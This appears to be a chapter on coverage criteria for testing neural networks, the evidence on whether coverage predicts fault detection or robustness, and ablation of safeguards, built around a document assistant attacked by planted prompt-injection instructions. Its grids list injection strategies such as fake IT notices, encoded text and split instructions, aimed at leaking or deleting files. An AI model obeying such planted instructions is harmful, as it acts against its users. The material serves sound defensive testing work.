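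The criterion can compare whole suites but not single tests. *DeepGini* (2019) explains that one input usually gives each neuron one value inside its range, so it reaches only one section per neuron. With five sections per neuron, almost every test on its own scores 20 per cent, however unusual it is.

Two other criteria from Ma and colleagues count only outputs outside the training range, which they regard as corner cases:

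- boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons)
- strong-activation coverage = (neurons pushed above their range) / (number of neurons)

If a fourth test drives the neuron's output to 12, its strong-activation coverage is 100 per cent and its boundary coverage is 50 per cent. With ReLU, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50 per cent here, because the function has no outputs below 0 and the neuron already reached 0 on the training data. Boundary coverage that stays at 50 per cent may therefore reflect a limit of the activation function rather than a gap in the tests.

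The range also depends on how much training data the tester runs. If the neuron's highest output on a sample of 1,000 texts is 8, an output of 9 counts as a corner case, although the full training data would have shown it to be ordinary. Ren and colleagues say testers mostly choose the sample size by trial and error. A small sample gives a narrower range, which makes it easier to score well on boundary coverage.

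### Distance from the training data

Surprise adequacy measures how far a test input is from the training data, using the outputs of a whole layer. In the version based on distances, the tester records these outputs for every training example, finds the example most similar to the test input within the class the model assigned to it, and calculates

surprise = (distance from the test input to that example) / (distance from that example to the nearest example of another class)

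Suppose the model classifies a test image as a 7. The nearest 7 in the training data is 2 units away, and that 7 is 4 units from the nearest image of a different digit. The surprise is 2/4, or 0.5. Yuan and colleagues describe two other versions. One is based on how likely the outputs are given the training data, and the other uses stored averages to avoid comparing each test with every training example.

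The tester turns surprise into coverage by setting a maximum score, dividing the range of scores into equal buckets and counting the buckets that contain a test. With a maximum of 2 and ten buckets, four tests that score 0.1, 0.15, 0.5 and 1.3 fill three buckets, or 30 per cent. If the tester raises the maximum to 4 and keeps the bucket width, there are twenty buckets and coverage falls to 15 per cent. Visual noise may be the only input that can fill the extra buckets.

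The number of buckets can also make full coverage impossible. Byun and colleagues set it at two or three times the number of tests they planned to select, to make sure they could find enough tests that each filled a new bucket. That made sense for selecting tests, but it meant the selected suite could never score above 50 or 33 per cent respectively.

### Neurons in combination

One way to require the clown is to count combinations of neurons. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, which does this for groups of *t* neurons within a layer. If each neuron is either on or off, a pair has four possible states. The four neurons in the earlier table form six pairs, with 24 possible states in total. At a threshold of 0.5, the two tests produce 11 of these, or 46 per cent, compared with a neuron coverage of 75 per cent.

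Sun and colleagues instead adapted modified condition/decision coverage. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as its conditions. Under sign-sign coverage, a suite covers a pair of connected neurons in adjacent layers if it contains two inputs that meet one requirement. Switching from one input to the other must change the sign of both neurons, but of no other neuron in the earlier layer. Coverage is the share of connected pairs that the suite covers.

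Their example is a small network in which neurons A, B and C feed neuron D. The table gives each neuron's sum before ReLU. To get D's sum, ReLU first replaces any negative value of A, B or C with zero, and the results are then combined as 2A − 7B + C.

| Neuron | First input | Second input | Sign changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1 | yes |
| B | 0 | 2 | no (0 counts as positive) |
| C | −0.1 | −1 | no |
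| D | 0.8 | −14 | yes |

The two inputs cover the pair A and D, but A did not cause D to change sign. If only A had changed, D would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. If only B had changed, D would have dropped to −13.2. The tests of the email filter kept the other conditions fixed, whereas sign-sign coverage fixes only their signs and lets their sizes change. Sign-sign coverage is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the criterion it imitates. Sun and colleagues supplement it with three related criteria that also count changes in a neuron's value, but the developer has to decide how large a change must be to matter.

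The condition on the other neurons is hard to meet in a wide layer. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, 999 must keep their signs while one changes, and two ordinary photographs will almost never meet that condition. Sun and colleagues construct suitable inputs, either by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities or by following gradients.

### Covariance and causal links

Yuan and colleagues object to dividing neurons into on and off at all, because their outputs are continuous and the neurons in a layer work together. Their criterion, NLC, measures how much the outputs of a layer vary and how strongly they vary together:

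NLC = sum over layers of [ (1/*m*²) × sum over all pairs *i*, *j* of |cov(*i*, *j*)| ]

Here *m* is the number of neurons in the layer, and cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons *i* and *j* across the tests. The covariance is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron's output with itself is its variance.

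Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a suite of two tests produces outputs of (0, 0) and (2, 2). Both variances are 1 and so is the covariance, which the formula counts twice, so NLC is 4/4, or 1. The tester then adds tests with outputs of (0, 2) and (2, 0). The suite is more varied because it now includes every combination of high and low, but its NLC drops to 2/4, or 0.5, because the neurons no longer rise and fall together and their covariance is 0.

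Because the score can fall when tests are added, Yuan and colleagues update it only when it rises. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If (0, 0) and (2, 2) come first, the score is 1 and the other two tests don't change it. If (2, 2) comes last, the score reaches 0.67 after three tests and stays there. Ren and colleagues found the same sensitivity to order when they applied this version to language models.

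NLC also has no upper limit, so it isn't a percentage. Multiplying every neuron's output by 10 makes it 100 times larger. Yuan and colleagues report a score of 1,279.81 for one set of film reviews on a text model. A tester can compare that score with another suite's score on the same model, but it doesn't show how much remains untested.

Causality-aware coverage does give a share. Ren and colleagues describe it as a test of how many of a network's connections a statistician could rediscover from the neurons' outputs alone:

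causal coverage = (real connections recovered from the test outputs) / (all real connections)

The procedure tests one connection at a time. It reduces the influence of other neurons that might explain the link, then checks whether the two neurons' outputs still depend on each other. Suppose three neurons each feed four others, which makes 12 connections. If the procedure detects three of them from the test outputs, coverage is 25 per cent. If a neuron gave the same output on every test, none of its connections would be detected, because no other neuron's output could vary with it. Scores can be very low. Ren and colleagues used only three layers of each model, and their ordinary test texts reached 1.7 per cent coverage on Llama-2.

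### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

Researchers developed most of these criteria on image classifiers. Current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words) through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A tester has to decide which of the many numbers inside a block to count as neurons.

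Ren and colleagues count four sets of numbers: the combined outputs of the attention heads, the attention module's final output, the inner layer of the feed-forward network and that network's final output. They leave out the queries, keys and values computed inside the attention module. The queries and keys determine how much each token attends to the others, and the values carry the information that the module then combines. Another tester could reasonably include these three sets and get a different coverage figure.

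Each of these neurons also produces an output for every token, so a text of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 outputs per neuron. Ren and colleagues average them. This makes the calculation manageable, but it could hide a neuron's response to a planted instruction, which is what matters most in the document assistant. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on the 20 tokens of a planted instruction and 0 on the other 1,980. Its average is 0.05, far below any of the thresholds in their study. The tester could use the highest output instead, but then a few long documents might cover nearly every neuron.

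### Which criteria become too costly

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 has 32 blocks. Three of the four sets of neurons in each block contain 4,096 neurons and the inner feed-forward layer contains 11,008, which makes 745,472 in total. If each set counts as a layer, the amount that a tester must track grows as follows:

| Criterion | What the tester tracks | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
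| Neuron coverage | Each neuron | 745,472 |
| k-multisection coverage, *k* = 100 | Each section of each neuron | 75 million |
| NLC | Each pair *i*, *j* within a layer | 5.5 billion |
| Combinations of two neurons | Four states of each pair in a layer | 11 billion |
| Combinations of three neurons | Eight states of each group of three in a layer | 66 trillion |

The first two need little memory. The third would take about 22 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which is a lot but possible on a server. Ren and colleagues ruled out combinations of neurons and criteria that follow paths of neurons through several layers, because the resources they need grow exponentially with the size of the groups or the length of the paths.

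They also left out sign-sign coverage, which is slow to compute because it compares tests in pairs. For 5,000 tests, that means checking the neurons' signs for about 25 million ordered pairs. Yuan and colleagues had already found it infeasible on modern image classifiers. Surprise adequacy can be slow too, since two of its versions compare each new test with the stored outputs of every training example.

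Efficient code reduces some of this computing time. Yuan and colleagues found that coverage-guided testing programs spent over 80 per cent of their time calculating coverage, mostly because the code processed items one at a time. They rewrote the calculations as matrix operations, which made them more than 100 times faster. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, a program used neuron coverage to help choose which of 10,000 altered texts to develop further. This took about 97 seconds for models that classify text and 36 minutes for models that write it. Adding boundary and strong-activation coverage raised the time for models that write text to just over two hours.

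Many developers are limited more by their access to the model than by cost. All these criteria require the outputs of individual neurons, so Ren and colleagues could test only models with published weights. If the document assistant runs on another company's model and its developer sees only the replies, the developer can't calculate any of the criteria.

### Combinations of input conditions

Anyone who knows what a system is for can count kinds of input instead. They list the conditions that might matter and check which combinations the tests include. For the assistant, these conditions might be the file type, where the attacker hides the instruction, the language it is written in and the action the attacker wants. With three options for each, there are 3⁴, or 81, combinations.

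Testing all of them is feasible here, but the number grows quickly, and ten conditions with three options would make 59,049. Engineers therefore often test combinations *t* at a time. With *t* = 2, every pair of options has to appear together in at least one test. Four conditions form six pairs, each with nine combinations of options, so there are 54 things to cover. Each test covers six of them, and nine well-chosen tests are enough:

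| Test | File | Hiding place | Language | Action demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PDF | Body | English | Send an email |
| 2 | PDF | Comment | Spanish | Share a folder |
| 3 | PDF | Hidden text | Chinese | Delete a file |
| 4 | Spreadsheet | Body | Spanish | Delete a file |
| 5 | Spreadsheet | Comment | Chinese | Send an email |
| 6 | Spreadsheet | Hidden text | English | Share a folder |
| 7 | Email | Body | Chinese | Share a folder |
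| 8 | Email | Comment | English | Delete a file |
| 9 | Email | Hidden text | Spanish | Send an email |

These nine tests cover 100 per cent of the combinations of two options, 33 per cent of the combinations of three (36 of 108) and 11 per cent of the full combinations (9 of 81). If the assistant fails only on English instructions in spreadsheet comments, all nine tests will miss the failure, because it needs three options together and none of the tests combines those three. A claim of "full combinatorial coverage" is therefore incomplete unless the developer gives the value of *t*.

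### A learned map of valid inputs

A photograph has no obvious list of conditions. Byun and colleagues train a second neural network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image. Similar images get similar numbers, which therefore work like coordinates on a map. The tester divides each of the *d* coordinates into *k* ranges that contain equal numbers of training images and calculates

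manifold combination coverage = (cells that contain at least one test image) / *k*^*d*

Byun and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits, using two coordinates with ten ranges each, which gives 100 cells. A set of 45 test images fills 34 of them, because some images are similar enough to share a cell. The set deliberately left out all 2s and 6s. The autoencoder can also run in reverse to generate images that belong in the empty cells, and some of the generated images were 2s and 6s. This is a considerable advantage over neuron coverage, because a tester who learns that a particular neuron never passed the threshold has little idea which images to add.

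The map does not depend on the model under test, so a developer can keep using it as the model changes. It takes some effort to build. The autoencoders had 13 to 38 million parameters, while the largest model tested with them had under a million. In their main experiments, Byun and colleagues divided each of seven coordinates into five or six ranges, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Even if each of 10,000 tests filled a different cell, they would cover only 12.8 or 3.6 per cent of the cells.

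Some cells may also be impossible to fill, because the method spreads the training images evenly along each coordinate separately, and some combinations of coordinates may match no real image. This makes a low score hard to interpret. The autoencoder also learns from existing images, so a kind of scene missing from them may have no sensible place on the map. A high score therefore doesn't show that the tests cover scenes nobody collected.

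### Declared operating conditions

Engineers can list the conditions in which a self-driving car is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. Suppose the developer declares four types of road, three kinds of weather and three kinds of light (day, dusk and night), which gives 36 combinations. If road tests have included 27 of them, coverage is 75 per cent.

The developer can raise that figure without further testing. If eight of the nine untested combinations are at night, removing night from the declaration leaves 24 combinations, of which 23 have been tested, or 96 per cent. This is honest if the system is then disabled at night, but misleading if owners can still switch it on.

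A simple count also gives equal weight to rare and common conditions. The nine missing combinations could account for 1 per cent or 40 per cent of the distance customers drive. A developer who knows roughly how often each combination occurs can report the share of expected use that the tests cover, as well as the share of combinations.

### Grids of harm and attack

For language models, testers often arrange prompts in a grid, with types of harm along one side and attack strategies along the other. The assistant's developer might sort the 300 test documents like this:

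| Harm | Plain command | Fake notice from IT | Encoded text | Other language | Split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks a file | 90 | 60 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Sends a false email | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Deletes a file | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes a meeting | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grid has 4 × 5, or 20, cells, and 11 contain at least one document, so coverage is 55 per cent. The grid also shows that no document splits its instruction into pieces and that more than half of the suite consists of plain commands.

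However, the same 300 documents can give different percentages depending on how the developer draws the columns. If the developer merges the first two columns into "undisguised" and the other three into "disguised", there are eight cells and the documents fill six, or 75 per cent. If the developer instead splits "encoded text" into three kinds of code, and all 17 encoded documents use the same kind, there are 28 cells and coverage is 39 per cent.

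Coverage also depends on how many documents a cell needs to count as covered. A single document is enough in this count, but with a minimum of ten, only six of the 20 cells would qualify and coverage would be 30 per cent. Even ten passed tests are weak evidence about a cell. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a cell's failure rate is below 1 per cent, the developer would need 299 suitable documents in that cell with no failures, or 5,980 for all 20 cells.

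A grid can contain only the strategies its author has thought of. If attackers begin to hide instructions in images, adding a column for that strategy expands the grid to 24 cells and lowers coverage from 55 to 46 per cent. A developer who doesn't add the column can keep reporting 55 per cent.

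## Does higher coverage mean better tests or a more robust model?

Suppose the document assistant's developer fills most of the empty cells in the grid, and coverage rises from 55 to 90 per cent. The developer might conclude that the new suite finds more faults, that retraining the model on the new tests will make it more robust, or that the high figure is a sign of a robust model. People often confuse these claims, but each needs its own experiment. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on image classifiers and with criteria that count neurons.

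Many of those criteria came into use before anyone had checked them thoroughly. Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that the criteria depend on the assumption that coverage correlates with a suite's ability to reveal errors, and that nobody yet knew whether this was true.

### Larger suites score higher anyway

Under most criteria, adding a test can't lower coverage, and it can't reduce the number of faults found. Both therefore tend to rise as a suite grows, even if coverage itself doesn't help find faults. Suppose the assistant obeys 2 per cent of planted instructions, scattered at random. A suite of 30 documents has a 45 per cent chance of catching at least one failure, and a suite of 300 has a 99.8 per cent chance. The larger suite will probably also fill more cells of the grid. A developer comparing the two might attribute the higher chance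 of catching a failure to the extra cells, when it came from the extra 270 documents.

A fair comparison uses suites of the same size, or measures how much coverage rises when an equal number of harmless tests is added instead. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, using a criterion that counts the different combinations of most active neurons in each layer. The count rose almost linearly as they added images altered to fool the classifier. It rose by almost the same amount when they added the unaltered originals instead, and they concluded that the criterion was almost equivalent to counting the images.

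The inventors of neuron coverage borrowed from a theory about ordinary software that was itself in dispute. Yan and colleagues write that many important studies support a link between code coverage and software quality. But *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Inozemtseva and colleagues that found no link between code coverage and the detection of defects.

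### Finding faults with 100 images

Harel-Canada and colleagues controlled for suite size by giving every suite 100 images. They built 2,095 suites for six image classifiers and two models that steer a car. Standard attacks barely change neuron coverage, so the researchers modified two attacks by adding a term that rewards even activity across the neurons of a layer. This pushes less active neurons above the threshold for being counted as covered. They varied the weight of this term to produce suites with different coverage.

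They then measured how often the altered images fooled the model, how natural the images looked according to two automatic scores, and how evenly the model's answers were spread over the classes. If neuron coverage were a good guide to a suite's quality, it should have correlated strongly and positively with all three. They counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
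|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of the model's answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The model's answers became less balanced because raising coverage pushed them towards classes whose images already activate more neurons.

This is good evidence that neuron coverage is unreliable as a goal, but weaker evidence that it does harm. For fault detection, 36 per cent of the correlations were positive, including several moderate ones on a single classifier, ResNet56. The extra term also competed with the main purpose of the attack, whose average success rate fell from 65 per cent with the term switched off to 53 per cent at its lowest weight and 35 per cent at its highest. A search with two goals will usually do worse on each, so some of this drop may come from the method rather than from high coverage. Harel-Canada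 and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation, not causation, and that neuron coverage may still have uses.

Yan and colleagues modified a gradient attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched for errors. The attack still succeeded almost every time on all eight of their classifiers. A tester can therefore add many failing inputs to a suite with little effect on its coverage.

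### Coverage-guided search against gradient attacks

A tester may care more about whether coverage helps to find failures than about correlations. DeepHunter alters images at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and uses coverage to decide which ones to alter further. Yan and colleagues compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the model's gradients, using 1,000 images per model. PGD fooled seven of the eight classifiers more often than DeepHunter did. On one of those seven, which reads house numbers, PGD succeeded with every image and DeepHunter with 61.7 per cent. On the eighth classifier, DeepHunter succeeded with 94.4 per cent and PGD with 88.7 per cent.

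Two years later, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, adding a deeper classifier, a dataset of satellite photographs and a faster gradient attack. Gradient attacks again produced significantly more failures than DeepHunter (p < 0.001). They also tested whether DeepHunter produced fewer failures because it used changes such as rotation and blurring, which gradient attacks cannot make. They compared a version that could only change pixel values with one that could only move, stretch, rotate or blur the image. The two did about equally well (p = 0.45), so those changes probably did not explain the difference between DeepHunter and the gradient attacks.

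Developers may still have reason to use tools like DeepHunter. If a camera could be knocked out of alignment, they need to test the model on rotated images, which a standard gradient attack will not produce. But that benefit comes from the rotations. To show that coverage helps, DeepHunter would have to outperform a program that makes the same changes without measuring coverage.

### Retraining on the tests

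When a test reveals a fault in ordinary software, a programmer changes the faulty code. But the developer of a neural network usually adds the failed tests to the training data and retrains the model, which can change its behaviour on any input.

Yan and colleagues retrained two versions of each classifier, one on DeepHunter's images and the other with PGD adversarial training, which keeps generating new attacked images as the model changes. The table shows the accuracy of one of the house-number classifiers.

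| Version | Ordinary images | DeepHunter's images | Images attacked with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.7% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Retrained on DeepHunter's images | 94.0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| Retrained with PGD | 85.8% | 71.3% | 46.6% |

Each method helped only against the changes it used in training. After retraining on DeepHunter's images, seven of the eight classifiers still classified no more than 1.1 per cent of images correctly under PGD. The eighth had failed during retraining and performed at chance level even on ordinary images. A developer who reports that "coverage-guided retraining improved robustness" therefore has to specify which changes the model became more robust to.

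Yang and colleagues found a similar split. Retraining with gradient attacks reduced accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024), and it did not repair the failures even when DeepHunter could only change pixel values, as gradient attacks do.

None of this isolates the effect of coverage, because the two kinds of training differ in many other ways. Yang and colleagues came closer by taking altered images that a classifier got wrong and separating those that raised coverage from those that did not. They then retrained models on one group or the other and compared them on 11 measures, including the error rate under attack and the model's confidence in its wrong answers. None of the differences was significant, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487.

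The study may have missed a real difference because it had too few models, since p-values were as low as 0.079. But both groups of tests were failures produced by the same program, and they differed in whether they raised coverage. If raising coverage made a test more valuable for retraining, the advantage should have appeared in this comparison.

Adding tests that raised coverage did not steadily improve robustness either. Yan and colleagues enlarged a training set in ten steps of 250 images. Coverage grew, but none of their robustness measures improved consistently. Yang and colleagues got the same result.

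### A high figure as a sign of a robust model

A coverage figure does not depend on whether the model's answers were right. The grid would show 55 per cent coverage whether the assistant obeyed the planted instruction in all 300 documents or in none of them. Neuron coverage is also independent of correctness, because testers calculate it from the activity inside the model without looking at the correct labels.

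High coverage could still correlate with robustness. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this on 100 image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 models on handwritten digits or small colour photographs, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, producing another 75 models. They calculated 25 measures, including eight coverage criteria, and used more than 6,100 GPU hours for the study.

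They measured robustness mainly with the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an image must change before the model's answer can change. A higher score means a more robust model. They also calculated each model's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much its output can change for a given change in input.

To compare the measures, they used Kendall's rank correlation. Take every possible pair of models and check whether the one with higher coverage also has the higher robustness score. Ignoring ties, the correlation is

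(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

When all models were tested on the same images, the correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores was between −0.16 and −0.29. A value of −0.2 means that the model with higher coverage was less robust in 60 per cent of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive result for any criterion was a weak correlation between strong-activation coverage and the CLEVER score on the colour photographs.

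Dong and colleagues then compared changes in coverage with changes in robustness. If coverage-based testing works as intended, the models whose test sets gained the most coverage from attacked images should also have gained the most robustness from retraining on such images. They found no positive correlation between the two for any criterion.

They offer two tentative explanations. A few images can produce high coverage, so the criteria may be too weak to distinguish robust models from fragile ones. Retraining may also change a model so much that tests of the old model reveal little about the new one.

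The weak negative correlation is not a good reason to prefer models with low coverage. The results varied between families of models, and one family, GoogLeNet, often showed the opposite pattern to the others. The CLEVER score is also only an estimate of robustness. The study does show that a buyer who knew only the coverage figures would have had almost no idea which of the 100 models were robust.

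### Blaming the early criteria

Yuan and colleagues accept that the existing neuron criteria correlate little with the quality of a test suite, so they proposed NLC, the criterion based on covariance. They argue that a network makes predictions by approximating distributions through successive layers, which counting individual neurons does not capture.

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* also became more positive in a revised version of July 2023, which reports some positive conclusions about the usefulness of existing criteria and contrasts them with the negative findings of all earlier studies. In particular, criteria based on the network's structure complemented non-structural criteria such as surprise adequacy, which compares a test with the training data.

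Better criteria might plausibly succeed where neuron coverage failed, and Ren and colleagues tested this idea on transformer language models. They included NLC, causality-aware coverage (which counts recovered connections between neurons) and four older criteria.

### Errors and harmless typing mistakes

Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. They altered each text slightly in two ways, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. Because the two altered sets were the same size, the number of tests could not explain any difference in coverage between them.

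Errors raised coverage only slightly more than harmless changes did. For Llama-2 and similar models, harmless changes raised boundary coverage (which counts neurons pushed outside their training range) by 21.6 percentage points, and errors raised it by 22.1. The paper reports the average extra gain from errors, across all criteria and models, as 0.32 percentage points in its main finding and 0.28 in its running text, but both are so small that the discrepancy doesn't matter.

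Most of the differences were probably not due to chance. Ren and colleagues repeated the measurements on five subsamples, and errors added significantly more coverage than harmless changes in 16 of the 26 settings they could compare. But a statistically reliable difference can still be too small to use. A developer who sees boundary coverage rise by 22 points cannot tell whether the new tests contain thousands of failures or none.

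The results for causality-aware coverage give some support to Yuan and colleagues' general argument. On the Llama-2 type of model, coverage rose by 0.1 points with harmless changes and by 0.6 points with errors. That 0.5-point gap is large for this criterion, which started at only 1.7 per cent, though it is small beside the figures for boundary coverage. The average of 0.32 points hides this because it combines criteria with very different scales. The gap was smaller on the other two types of model, at 0.3 and 0.1 points, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

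NLC itself did badly. Adding errors to the original texts lowered its score in every case, because the altered texts were so similar to the originals that they reduced overall variation. The version whose score cannot fall gave inconsistent results.

### Near-copies and missing classes

The results for diversity were much better. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two other suites, each made of many slightly altered copies of a small subset of the originals. One had 5,000 texts and the other was larger. A good measure of diversity should rank the originals first, the larger suite of copies second and the smaller one third. For models that classify text, coverage produced this order in 26 of 33 settings.

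Suite size cannot explain why the originals ranked first for coverage, because the larger set of copies contained more texts. On Llama-2, boundary coverage was 45.0 per cent for the originals, 36.2 per cent for the larger set of copies and 26.3 per cent for the smaller one. A developer who padded a suite with rewordings would therefore have gained less coverage than one who collected new texts.

The criteria did equally well on models that write text, ranking the suites correctly in 18 of 22 settings. This brings the total to 44 of 55 settings (the paper gives the number of settings as 56, but its tables list 55). The two versions of NLC ranked the suites incorrectly in six of their ten settings, accounting for more than half of the 11 failures. Most of the other failures involved neuron coverage with a low threshold. On BERT, an older and smaller language model, neuron coverage at a threshold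 of 0.25 was 100 per cent for all three suites, so it could not rank them.

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues checked whether coverage could detect a missing class. They compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 settings, so it usually increased with both size and variety. On BERT, for example, with each neuron's range divided into 100 sections, coverage was 77.5 per cent for the smallest suite, 84.0 per cent for the larger single-class suite and 93.0 per cent for the two-class suite.

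These results show that neuron criteria can measure diversity, but not that testers need them to do so. If texts have labels, a tester can find a missing class by counting the labels. Near-copies are often easy to find by comparing the texts directly. These methods take less computation than measuring coverage and do not need access to the model's neurons. The criteria would be most useful if they could detect variety that the simpler methods miss, but Ren and colleagues did not compare coverage with those methods.

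### Finding more errors with three criteria

Coverage can also guide the creation of new tests. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 variants of 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided runs, the program kept any variant that raised coverage and altered it further.

| Guidance | Variants that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
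| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The paper reports the gain as 3.35 per cent in its introduction and 4.56 per cent in its abstract. In the results, the share of variants that caused an error rose by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, which matches the abstract. No comparison in the table gives 3.35. Guidance by all three criteria produced about 29 per cent more errors, so the gain is more useful than the 4.56 figure makes it seem. Neuron coverage alone added 15 errors, or 0.15 percentage points.

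The combined criteria also worked better on models that write text. Ren and colleagues measured the damage with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation or summary matches a reference text. Changes guided by all three criteria lowered the score by 10.65 per cent, compared with 7.11 per cent for unguided changes.

The comparison somewhat favors coverage because it fixes the number of variants rather than the computing time. Calculating coverage takes time that an unguided program could spend on more variants, and Ren and colleagues did not measure how many more errors it would have found with that time. The comparison is fair for a developer who has plenty of computing power but can check only a limited number of tests.

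These errors also come from small changes in wording. Ren and colleagues leave prompt injection to future work, and expect it to need new threat models and new ways of altering the input. So the document assistant's developer shouldn't assume the gain applies to planted instructions.

### Using coverage to find what is missing

If the developer has access to the model's internal outputs, they can check with little effort whether a neuron criterion is useful for planted instructions. They would compare its scores on two test suites, one containing 300 documents with many different tricks and the other containing 300 rewordings of a few of those tricks. Because the suites are the same size, a difference in score could not come from the number of documents. If the varied suite doesn't score clearly higher, the criterion can't help the developer judge how varied their own tests are.

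The grid of harms and attack strategies is useful without any such experiment. Its column for instructions split into pieces is empty, so the developer knows that the suite contains no evidence about that strategy, whether or not coverage correlates with robustness. The developer can write documents for the empty cells, run them and look at the failures.

The developer then learns from the results of those new tests. If the assistant obeys 12 of 20 documents with split instructions, the developer has found a serious fault. If it resists all 20, that is modest evidence that it can handle split instructions. Coverage rises by the same amount in both cases, so the rise adds nothing to that evidence.

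## How does removing one component show where robustness comes from?

Suppose the document assistant's developer has written documents for the empty cells of the grid, attacked the assistant adaptively, and measured a failure rate of 2 per cent. The developer still can't say how much each of the three safeguards contributes to that result. One may stop nearly every attack while another only delays replies. To find out, the developer can run an ablation, which compares the assistant with versions that each lack one safeguard.

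### From brain damage to machine learning

Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, trace ablation to neuroscience, where many early insights into what a brain region does came from the changes that followed damage to it. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, usually gets the credit for bringing the term into computer science, in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had designed every part of their speech systems but didn't know how much each part contributed to overall performance.

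Removing a component is informative only if the system can still do something without it. By the 1980s, AI researchers knew that if a program collapsed without a sophisticated component, they could put a simple one in its place. They also knew that finding some effect reveals little. A program that stores earlier results will obviously slow down without the store, and it is more useful to learn on which kinds of problem it slows down most.

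Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that too many papers propose several changes at once without proper ablations. Sometimes a single change produced the whole gain, but readers believe that they need all the changes. Proposing several changes also makes the research look more thorough than it was.

### The effect of a single part

Let R(S) be the robustness score of the full system S, where higher is better. The effect of part *i* is

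effect(*i*) = R(S) − R(S without *i*)

For the assistant, R could be the share of the 300 documents in which it resists the planted instruction. If the full assistant resists it in 294 documents (98 per cent) and the version without the output filter resists it in 276 (92 per cent), the filter's effect is 6 percentage points.

Removing one component is called a leave-one-out ablation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for new researchers in engineering and computer science, describes two alternatives. An add-one-in ablation starts from a baseline and adds the parts one at a time. A component swap replaces a part with a simpler one.

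The first two designs can give very different figures for the same part. In this hypothetical example, the assistant fails 60 per cent of the time with no safeguards and 2 per cent with all three:

| Safeguard | Failure rate before and after adding it, in this order | Gain from adding it | Failure rate of the full assistant without it | Loss from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 60% → 40% | 20 points | 5% | 3 points |
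| Training | 40% → 8% | 32 points | 12% | 10 points |
| Output filter | 8% → 2% | 6 points | 8% | 6 points |

The gains from adding the three safeguards one at a time sum to 58 points, which is the whole improvement. The losses from removing each one separately sum to only 19, because the other two stop many of the attacks that the missing one would have stopped. The input filter adds 20 points when it is added first but would add only 3 if it were added last, so a developer who reports an add-one-in ablation should give the order. The 3-point figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to drop the input filter from the finished assistant.

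Krishnamachari considers swapping a part for a simpler one the most rigorous design when the part has a natural simpler counterpart. Suppose the output filter blocks a quarter of the actions the model proposes and cuts the failure rate from 8 to 2 per cent. A filter that blocked a quarter of them at random would also stop some attacks, and would cut the rate to 6 per cent. Removing the filter would show only the total effect of 6 percentage points, while the swap shows that 2 of those points come from blocking a lot of actions and 4 from blocking the right ones.

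Researchers can also ablate the input. Blandfort and colleagues cite a study that masked the foreground of images to check that a classifier wasn't relying on the background. The assistant's developer could delete the planted instruction from each test document and rerun the input filter. If the filter still flags most of the cleaned documents, it is probably reacting to something else they share, such as the template used to write them.

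### Switching a part off or retraining without it

The developer can switch off a filter in seconds. The training is harder to remove, because its effects are spread through the model's parameters. The developer needs a copy of the model from before that training, or has to train a new one.

Even when a component can be switched off, retraining the model without it can give a different result. Suppose the model learned to resist planted instructions from documents that had already passed through an input filter, which removed most crude injections. When the developer switches the filter off, those injections reach the model and the failure rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent. If the developer instead retrains the model without the filter, it learns to resist crude injections too, and the rate might rise only to 3 per cent.

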